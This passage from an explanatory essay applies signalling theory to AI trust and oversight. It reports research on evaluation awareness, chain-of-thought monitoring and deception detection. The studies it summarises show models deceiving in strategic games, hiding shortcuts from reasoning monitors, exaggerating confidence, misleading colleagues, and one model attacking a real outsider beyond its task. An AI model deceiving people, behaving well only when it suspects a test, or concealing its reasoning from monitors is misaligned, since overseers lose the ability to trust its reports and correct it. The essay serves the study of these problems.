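Rivals seem to have rated a model by how often it did what it announced, and paid little attention to whether it otherwise did more or less. When Claude's action scored below 200, it matched the announcement 84% of the time. When the action scored between 200 and 500, it went further than the announcement 70% of the time, and above 500 it did so 60% of the time. In one game Claude announced nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened a strategic nuclear attack (850). GPT-5.2 drew the opposite complaint from Claude, which called it a bluffer because it had twice announced nuclear posturing and then done less. A rival worried about a surprise attack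 should have found Claude's mild announcements less reassuring than GPT-5.2's, yet the two models received almost the same ratings.

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it later, and that rivals failed to adapt even though they could see its record. But these percentages make the pattern look easier to spot than it was, because they group turns by the action Claude took, which its rival did not know in advance. An extreme action is also more likely than a mild one to exceed whatever the model announced. To judge how far to trust an announcement, a rival would need to know how often announcements of that kind preceded a more extreme action.

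A rival also saw each announcement only on the next turn, alongside the action. The ratings therefore measure a reputation for keeping one's word, not how much a model believes an announcement before it knows what the other side has done.

Jervis thought that people see others' behaviour as more calculated than it is. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake about Claude, if Payne is right that Claude escalated deliberately. It attributed the gaps between Claude's words and actions to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation.

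The games provide no evidence about how models judge reassurance. The list of moves included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game, so no rival had to decide whether a concession was sincere.

### Restraint before a deadline

In one game, GPT-5.2 faced Gemini with a deadline at turn 20. For 18 turns GPT-5.2 mostly held back and often did less than it had announced. On turn 18, for example, it announced a move scoring 350 and took one scoring 80. Gemini cited this record when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign, scoring 725, and chose it. The simulation sometimes makes a nuclear move more severe to represent an accident, and it escalated this one to all-out nuclear war. Gemini could see what had happened but not that part of it was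 an accident.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it intended to. There is little sign of a long deception in the record, and the approaching deadline is a simpler explanation for its behavior. On the last turn GPT-5.2 took the action it had announced, and it privately described the move as a limited strike on military targets to stop its opponent before the deadline.

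In either case, Gemini made the mistake of giving too much weight to its opponent's early restraint. A player that would never use nuclear weapons and one that would use them only to avoid certain defeat may behave alike until defeat is close. Early restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a player will do in the last few turns, just as a rising state's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. In another game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it did not adjust its forecast enough and predicted only a threat.

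In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The games with deadlines also used scenarios with different stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### Promises over a shared bill

In July 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested in *When Agents Lie* whether models rely on announcements they hear before acting. They put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 into groups of five for ten rounds of six games. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then acted. The announcements were cheap talk, since breaking one carried no penalty.

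In one game, five diners split a bill equally. If all of them order the cheap meal, each earns 3 points, and if all order the expensive one, each earns 2. But any diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.8 points, whatever the others order.

When models acted against their announcements, they had usually planned to do so before making them. In the games where this happened most, the models' plans already described the deception more than 90% of the time. The researchers showed each model its plan again before it acted, which may have encouraged it to follow through. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2, for example, broke 97% of its announcements in the dinner game and 15% in a game that rewarded coordinated effort.

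Llama earned less than the other models when Shi and colleagues mixed them. A single Llama dining with four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82 points a round, while the GPT-5.2 copies averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude copies averaged 2.62. The researchers conclude that Llama treated the others' announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding.

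Llama's trust was only partial, however. These payoffs imply that, if the other four always ordered the expensive meal, Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. In groups of five Llamas, the models almost always announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they followed neither their own announcements nor one another's.

The behaviour of GPT-5.2 and Claude doesn't show that they distrusted anyone. Ordering the expensive meal gives a higher payoff even if every promise to order a cheap one is true, so a model would order the same thing whether it believed all the promises or none of them.

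The models also scored one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each round. When one Claude dined with four copies of GPT-5.2, both models began by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they honestly announced that they would order the expensive meal. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, though neither model had become more generous. The scores evidently reflected whether a model's announcements were accurate, even when it announced a selfish choice.

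A rational observer would have given these promises little weight from the start because lying carried no penalty, but Llama gave them some weight in all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues did not vary the penalty for lying, so their results cannot show whether any of the models would have trusted a promise more if lying had carried one.

### Claims that the observer can check

The game in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, February 2026) comes closer to varying how easily a sender can lie. One model described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. In the shorter version, the sender knew 12 facts, half of which the receiver could check for a fee. The sender also owed a fee for each claim it made and a penalty if a check exposed a lie. The receiver then estimated all 12 facts, and its payoff was its accuracy minus its fees.

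Mahmud and colleagues found that good senders tended to be poor receivers. The ratings in the table combine the shorter version with a longer one that used 24 facts. The last two columns come from the shorter version.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
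| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

The top four models rank in roughly opposite order in the two roles, but GPT-4.1 mini ranks last in both, so the evidence for an inverse relationship comes from only four models.

All five receivers were about equally accurate, and their payoffs differed mainly because some spent far more on checks. Kimi and GPT-4.1 mini did badly because they spent too much on checks, not because they were especially gullible. This differs from the gap Quek found between human signallers and receivers, where receivers failed to respond to what a threat had cost.

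The receivers differed in which claims they rejected, where a rejection is any estimate that differed from the sender's claim. Weighted by importance, about 39% of the claims GPT-5 mini rejected were true, compared with 26% for Gemini.

Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, to see how the receiver's suspicion depends on the sender's chance of getting caught. When they removed the checks and made claims free, Grok lied much more. GPT-5 mini rejected more true claims, assumed worse about facts that Grok left out and became less accurate. When GPT-5 mini could see the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead.

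Of the experiments with language models, this comparison gives the best evidence that a model discounts an act more when it is easier to fake. The researchers told GPT-5 mini the rules, and it grew more suspicious when lying became safer, as theory predicts. But Grok's messages changed along with the rules, so GPT-5 mini may have reacted to wilder claims rather than to the missing checks. Showing it the same messages under both sets of rules would separate these explanations. The researchers would also have to compare its doubts with the actual share of lies to learn whether it had become too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

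### Punishment in public and in private

How much observers discount an act may also depend on whether the actor knew that others would learn of it. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) varied this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2025. It repeated a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues, which had found that people trust those who pay to punish selfishness.

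One player receives $10 and shares none of it. A witness can pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. The witness then plays a trust game with a newcomer, who decides how much money to entrust to the witness. GPT-4o played the witness and the newcomer with invented personalities, because without them it always paid to punish.

| Share of the money | People, 2016 | GPT-4o with personalities | GPT-4o also asked about its partner |
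|---|---|---|---|
| Entrusted to witnesses who punished | 62% | 48% | 50% |
| Entrusted to witnesses who did not | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Returned by witnesses who punished | 45% | 59% | 55% |
| Returned by witnesses who did not | 37% | 49% | 45% |

In both versions with GPT-4o, witnesses who punished returned about 10 percentage points more than those who did not, so punishment was a sound index of trustworthiness. But newcomers ignored it, neither trusting punishers more nor discounting what they had done, until the researchers added a prompt asking what kind of person the partner was and how they might respond.

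Cross and colleagues then told some witnesses that the newcomer would learn what they did, and told others that their actions would stay private. 64.8% of witnesses punished in public, compared with 48.9% in private. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of those who punished in public would not have done so in private.

These figures can be used to estimate how much a rational newcomer should discount public punishment. Suppose that the quarter who punished only because others would know returned 45%, like the witnesses who did not punish. The other three-quarters must then have returned about 58% for the average to be 55%. A newcomer should therefore expect 58% back after discovering a private punishment and 55% after seeing a public one. Compared with the 45% expected from a witness who did not punish, public punishment would raise the expected return by about three-quarters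 as much as private punishment.

The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o would discount it by that much, because newcomers in the private condition never learned whether the witness had punished. To test this, researchers could tell every newcomer about the punishment but tell only some that the witness had expected it to stay secret. Gambetta and Przepiorka made a similar comparison in their experiment on students' generosity.

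GPT-4o is also an imperfect stand-in for human observers, because its newcomers varied much less than people did. The amounts they entrusted to punishers had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. A simulation with so little variation would be a poor way to study differences like those between hawks and doves.

### Trust in a teammate's record

Models can also judge one another by past performance. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) measured this by how much models paid to check their teammates' work. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four arithmetic puzzles into a password. Each knew only its own answer and could spend one of its four coins to check another agent's answer. An agent that submitted a wrong password died. If no agent submitted a password in a round, one died at random. Three of the agents were copies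 of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined whether its answers were right or wrong.

The table shows how many checks the team made per game, on all its members.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Scripted teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
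| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the models checked far less once the scripted teammate had proved reliable. After the teammate made an early mistake, most of them still checked less than they would with a stranger, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7% without memory, while the two Claude models kept checking everyone about equally.

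Chen found that two mistakes in a row did more lasting damage than two mistakes several games apart. Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after mistakes in the first two games, compared with 24% after mistakes in the first and fifth games. For Claude Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The timing of the mistakes changed whom the models checked but hardly affected the total number of checks.

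Part of this difference comes from the averaging, since three of the nine games counted in the spread-out case came before the second mistake. But if Sonnet had reacted to that mistake as strongly as it did to two in a row, its average would have been about 46%. Reacting more strongly to consecutive mistakes is hard to justify rationally. If a teammate's reliability never changes, two mistakes should count the same whenever they happen, and if it does change, the more recent mistake should matter more. Chen suggests that the models remembered earlier games as a short story, in which two failures in a row looked like a pattern.

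Too much suspicion lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking everyone and had the lowest score in every condition. In the games with mistakes, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password.

The scripted teammate had no hidden aims, so the models were judging its reliability rather than its intentions. Even a hostile agent could give correct answers for several games and then betray the team. When the script made the teammate right for three games and wrong for the next two, Opus and Sonnet increased their checks only after the mistakes. Chen did not vary how much a hostile agent would lose by building a good record, so the experiment can't show whether the models would trust a record less if it were easier to fake. The samples were also small, with five runs for each model when the teammate was always right and ten for each pattern of mistakes.

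### Reacting to a message without judging its sender

A model may change its behaviour after a message for reasons unrelated to the sender's intentions. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari showed this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026) with four small open models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of copies played ten rounds of games with two possible moves. Without messages, the models switched moves between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each could send one sentence before moving, they switched 18.9% of the time and cooperated more.

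To test whether the models had believed each other's promises, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions with the message removed or replaced. Much of the message's effect did not depend on what the partner had said. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, and Qwen's own message, relabelled as its partner's, reduced it by 13.1. For Falcon, unrelated text had about as much effect as the real message.

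All four models took some account of their partners, since the effect of a selfish or cooperative message depended on the partner's last move. A wary observer would also compare words with recent behaviour, but the researchers measured how steady a model's choices were, not what it expected its partner to do.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (*When Numbers Start Talking*, October 2026) found that language models can react to numbers from another model even when that model was not told to communicate. They paired copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3) and had them exchange lists of ten numbers before choosing a move in a game. In single-round games, the receiver's choice was related to the numbers in 21 of 60 tests when the sender was told to communicate, in 23 of 57 when it was told only to produce random numbers, and in none of 53 when a computer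 program generated them. The receivers were reacting to something in the numbers that models produced, but apparently not to whether the sender was trying to communicate. The effects on cooperation followed no pattern common to all four models.

The trust that models report can also differ from the trust they show in their behavior. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (August 2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 by having two copies of a model talk to each other. After a short friendly conversation, one copy answered a questionnaire about trust, decided how much to invest with the other or heard arguments against its opinions. Friendly conversation made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments. But the trust they reported was either weakly correlated with the trust they showed or strongly negatively correlated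 with it.

A rational observer would give such cheap talk almost no weight. Reported trust is only weakly linked to actual trust, which is also a reason for caution about the credibility ratings in Payne's games and the trust scores at the shared dinners. Neither measure alone shows what a model would risk by relying on what its rival says.

### What the instructions and training text supplied

Some of the suspicion in these games came from the researchers' instructions. In the prompts, Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning, told the other side that this leader was prone to dramatic gestures, and required each model to assess its rival's credibility on every turn. Gemini, playing this leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, but Claude wrote something similar in the same role. GPT-4o used evidence about its partner only after it was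 prompted to consider what kind of person the partner was.

Small changes to a prompt can also alter how much a model checks. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a spending limit and a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked. In the longer version of the game, Grok then spent 19% less on checks and its payoff rose by 6%. Developers could therefore make a model more or less trusting without retraining it.

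Language models have also learned from decades of writing on strategy, including the theories that these games are supposed to test. When a model writes that backing down would damage its credibility, it may be repeating an argument from Schelling or his readers. Payne considers some of this learning useful because it lets models draw on relevant knowledge, and points out that the three models played very differently when given the same prompts. The differences are good evidence that the prompts did not determine the results, but they don't show that the models worked out the logic of signalling for themselves. If the models learned to reason from books that teach a theory, their agreement with that theory is only weak support for it.

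The games were also short. The dinners lasted 10 rounds, and the escape-room runs with mistakes lasted 11 games. AI systems that work together for months would have longer records to judge each other by, but a hostile system would also have more time to build a good record before it had anything to gain from betrayal.

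## AI models that suspect they are being tested

Developers and government testers use tests to try to predict how an AI model will behave in real use. In an alignment evaluation, they give the model a task along with an opportunity to cheat or cause harm, and see whether it takes the opportunity. If it doesn't, they treat its good conduct as an index of how it will behave in real use.

A test shows how a model will behave in real use if the model can't tell the two apart, or if it can but would act the same way in both. Otherwise the model may behave well only because it is being tested, just as the north could write its minister's cable to mislead the south once it knows that the south can read its code.

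Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. How much it weakens the evidence from a test depends on how well the model distinguishes tests from real use. A model might, for example, cause harm in 30% of the cases where it has the chance and suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test.

| Tests in which the model suspects a test | Real tasks in which it suspects a test | Harm in tests | Harm in real use |
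|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| 96% | 5% | 1.2% | 28.5% |
| 96% | 96% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The model in the middle row looks almost harmless in tests but is dangerous in use. The model in the last row is so suspicious that it mistakes real work for tests. Its test results therefore predict its real behaviour accurately, but only until it learns to recognise real work.

Testers could look only at the runs in which the model suspected nothing. In the middle row, that leaves about 4 runs in every 100, and there is a 24% chance that the model would behave well in all 4. Testers would also have to assume that a model that doesn't mention a test doesn't suspect one.

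### How often models suspect a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this each time, and the figure doesn't measure how often it suspects a test during real work. Models do sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the same report.

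Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 had voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also examined activity inside the model for suspicion that it had not put into words. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights that, in 43% of the test transcripts, this activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

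Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude always did so, evaluation awareness would do no harm. The 43% figure suggests that it often doesn't, but as cheema pointed out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that is slightly more polite when it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that steals passwords only when it doesn't suspect a test.

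### Good conduct with two explanations

In July 2026, AISI tested how well models could break into computer networks. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to attack a software developer unconnected to the test, while stating that this person was simulated.

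In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models also mentioned the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models had better intentions or had only recognised the test.

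A model can also behave well because it lacks the means to do harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same intentions might have gone ahead.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attempted an attack in 32% of runs. It might behave better with real targets.

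Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, and their work on the July incident supports that advice. They simulated the incident and put up to 16 pieces of evidence in the model's notes that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person outside the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5, when asked, more often answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. Its claim that the developer was simulated therefore looks more like an excuse than the reason for the attack.

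People in the survey experiments gave threatening acts more weight than reassuring ones. Testers likewise have good reason to give bad behavior more weight than good behavior when a model suspects it is in an alignment evaluation, because that suspicion gives it a motive to behave well but no motive to behave badly.

### Deception despite suspicion

AI models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in private messages that they would not work with a third, Bob, because he had harassed them, but one of the two had to be given the task with him. Alice's and Carol's agents could read these messages but had instructions to keep them private, and other agents kept asking why they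 wanted to avoid Bob's task. An agent could not be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the other task all at once.

The main analysis covers 140 agents running on seven models with publicly available weights. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled their colleagues without being told to. Of the 107, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 made no specific false claim, but gave a true consideration as if it were their real reason. Some of the models showed substantial evaluation awareness, and Taraz and colleagues found that it did not suppress deception.

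This finding is compatible with AISI's doubts about the newer Claude models. A model that suspects it is being tested can perform well only if it knows what the testers want to see. Attacking a stranger is plainly wrong, so a suspicious model knows to refrain. But in the simulated company, telling the truth would have exposed a harassed employee's secret, so a model might reasonably have thought a polite excuse was the right answer. The study covers only one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that its rates apply elsewhere. The study gives a reason not to dismiss every test a model recognises, but it doesn't show that models behave the same way in tests and in use.

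### How training can spoil written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use other AI models to check it for signs of bad intentions. The chain of thought is a good index as long as the model has to write to solve hard problems, because the text is then part of how the model reaches a decision.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for relying on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and that reasoning must be in readable language and match the computation the model actually performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour that the reasoning reveals, and do so better than it could from actions alone.

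The first condition is already weakening. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about six minutes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its previous models.

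Training can break the link between what a model writes and what it does, even if the model still writes a great deal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google discovered this by accident. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and if it only stops writing about them, it keeps whatever the shortcuts gain.

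Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved a great deal.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the model took a shortcut on some task, and that the model never mentions taking one unless it did. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 10% with the first figure but only to 27% with the second. Not mentioning a shortcut is still evidence that the model didn't take one, but much weaker evidence than before. An admission is as convincing as before, because the model only admits to shortcuts it took.

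Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this loss of information when an actor gains more by looking good. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who follows this policy has to leave alarming thoughts unpunished so that they remain visible.

An instruction may have a similar effect without any training. Taraz and colleagues told 100 agents never to lie on their employee's behalf. With the instruction, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without it, but the number whose reasoning acknowledged beforehand that the claim was false fell from 21 to 12. The sample is small, but the instruction seems to have mainly reduced these admissions rather than the lying.

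Even an honest record of a model's reasoning may not show that the model is lying. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged that a claim was false before they made it, but 18 of them then reasoned themselves out of that view. One read that Carol considered herself badly underprepared for a task and noted that calling her strong would contradict this, but eventually concluded that doing so was "not a lie".

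### Measuring what happens inside a model

Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did for evaluation awareness. This activity could be a better index than what the model says or does, because the model does not produce it for an audience.

Before researchers can trust a deception detector, they have to test it on cases where they already know whether the model was deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such cases are lacking. They focused on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an example with confidence, researchers must know what the model believed and wanted, which is what they hoped to learn from the detector.

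A misleading act may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is guessing what an opponent will think. A model that gives wrong answers because its training rewarded them could be like the dog or like the poker player, and a detector that works on habitual deception might miss deception that is planned.

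Many experiments also place the model in a fictional situation that encourages lying, so the model may be playing a role. A prompt can change what a model believes, so a false statement may be sincere. Mythos 5 claimed that its target was simulated but gave a different answer when researchers asked it separately, so it is hard to tell whether the claim was sincere.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems and thought each useful but insufficient. One is to detect false statements and ignore intentions. In the simulated company, such a detector could have caught at most the 41 agents that made false claims, and would have missed the 66 that misled their colleagues without making any. Another is to label examples using the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues thought this sound for the models of 2025, but it depends on the reasoning that Google's penalty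 made less reliable. A third is to train a model to deceive, but researchers still have to work out whether it has acquired a goal or a reflex.

A more promising method is to change the situation slightly and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if it were planned. Taraz and colleagues did this in a further experiment, in which a coworker asked to meet Alice at the only hour Bob was available. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted, and in eight of ten runs it then told the team that this fixed commitment prevented Alice from taking the task with Bob. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, the agents across all the models asked the coworker to move the appointment or declined it in 58 of 62 runs, so they evidently knew that it could be moved. Comparisons like this could supply some of the verified examples that a detector needs, though each takes considerable work and establishes a motive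 in only one kind of situation.

Internal measurements might also lose their value if developers used them in training, because training can shape a model's internal activity even though the model doesn't choose that activity to impress an observer. A model that lost reward whenever a detector found deception could learn to deceive in a way the detector doesn't recognise, much as Google's model learned not to mention shortcuts.

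### AI systems that gain from sounding confident

Researchers can avoid part of the labelling problem by telling a model the truth and then checking what it reports. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, did this with a model's confidence in its own work. In their game, an AI says whether it is likely to succeed at a task, and a user decides whether to pay it a fee or do the task herself. Doing it herself takes more effort than the fee is worth but always succeeds. She delegates only if

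chance of success > 1 − (effort − fee) / value of the finished task.

Suppose the finished task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself takes effort equal to 4, and the fee for delegating is 1. She should then delegate only if the AI has more than a 70% chance of success. Suppose also that 60% of tasks are easy for the AI and the rest are hard. It succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. The table shows what happens if the AI always reports high confidence on easy tasks and sometimes does so on hard ones, and she delegates whenever it reports high confidence.

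| Hard tasks on which the AI reports high confidence | Success rate when it sounds confident | User's average gain per task, compared with doing everything herself |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 56% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 66% | −0.4 |

In the last row, a user who understood what the AI was doing would stop delegating and avoid the loss of 0.4. But she could not recover the 1.2, because she could no longer tell from the reports which tasks are easy.

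Arghal and colleagues proved that, in a two-round version of the game, an AI that wants only to earn fees will not always report honestly. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when the AI failed after a confident report. The AI would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation for honesty. The AI may also have a reason to understate its confidence. The user sees how well it performs only when she hires it, so an AI that expects to fail can protect its reputation by discouraging her from hiring it. It under-reports in this way only if the user thinks honest AIs are a minority.

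They then put a language model in the AI's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In cases where the theory predicts that it should always exaggerate, it did so somewhat less often. By their calculation, its reports eliminated 68% of the benefit of delegation. About seven-tenths of that loss came from missing information, which the user could not have recovered no matter how well she understood the AI's incentives.

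The researchers gave the model the true probabilities, so they knew it was not mistaken about its abilities. They still could not rule out that it was playing a salesman because the game cast it as one. The model also exaggerated when it had to estimate its own accuracy on real tasks, so the exaggeration did not depend on being given the probabilities.

A user who responds to exaggeration by never delegating avoids bad work, but she also gets no results to judge AIs by. If an honest and capable AI arrives later, it will make the same confident reports as the others, and she won't be able to tell them apart.

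## Proposals for making intentions credible

Researchers have suggested ways for governments, AI companies and AI systems to make their intentions credible to observers who expect to be deceived. Each proposal can be judged by what an actor with bad intentions would have to give up or risk to do the same.

### Pledges and delays by AI companies

Such an actor could make an ethics pledge and give up almost nothing. Rosenstock (2023) pointed out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the people who write a company's AI principles may be sincere, but the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. The writers may have no control over the deadlines and sales targets that shape its conduct.

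A company can also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by publishing a good score on one test and leaving out bad scores on related ones. Rosenstock suggests that observers look for signals that are hard to send without behaving as the signal implies. Agreeing to an independent audit is a better sign than a pledge, because an audit is riskier for a company with something to hide. Companies can game any single measure, so observers do better to rely on several different ones.

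*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four mechanisms of costly signalling to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, sink costs in testing facilities, or accept installment costs by keeping track of the chips in its data centres. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost, since the developer may recover some of the money later.

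One of the brief's case studies concerns the release of language models. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the possible loss of revenue as an installment cost, and thought that accepting it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

A company that cared only about profit could also have delayed, giving up the same revenue and gaining the same reputation for caution. The delay is still some evidence, because a company that wanted to slow the race between developers would also have valued the delay for its own sake. But outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic gave up, or whether Claude was ready to sell. CSET defined costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it later backs down. The delay does not fit this definition well, because the revenue Anthropic lost would have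 been the same whether it later stayed cautious or became reckless.

Anthropic held back a model again in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking, though it published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and risks. A purely commercial company might have done the same to avoid blame for attacks. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Both delays are consistent with either view of the company, so they can't settle the dispute.

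### Evidence that outsiders can check

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer. By "benign" he means that a developer poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal its technology. They should also be confident that its statements about its tests and how people use its systems are complete and accurate. They should have good reason to think that it isn't planning to harm anyone, and that they would see signs of a change of plan in time to respond.

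One objection is that such evidence could expose trade secrets, private data or military plans. Brundage replies that arms control has faced the same problem. Rival states have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without giving away commercial secrets. Neutral auditors could likewise confirm a company's claims without publishing the underlying evidence. If the law required every company to disclose the same information, disclosure would not put honest companies at a disadvantage.

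Inspecting declared data centres reveals nothing about undeclared ones. Brundage therefore wants governments to track the chips used for AI and to pay whistleblowers who expose false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If a bounty raises each person's chance of reporting to 3%, the chance that nobody reports it falls to about 0.2%. The bounty makes concealment much riskier for a dishonest developer while placing little burden on an honest one.

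Bounties may also tempt people to invent or commit violations. Rosenstock recalls the story of British colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Brundage recognizes this danger and says the scheme would need careful design, including special protection for whistleblowers in military projects. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently and can report safely, which may be untrue where secrecy matters most.

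### A powerful state that promises restraint

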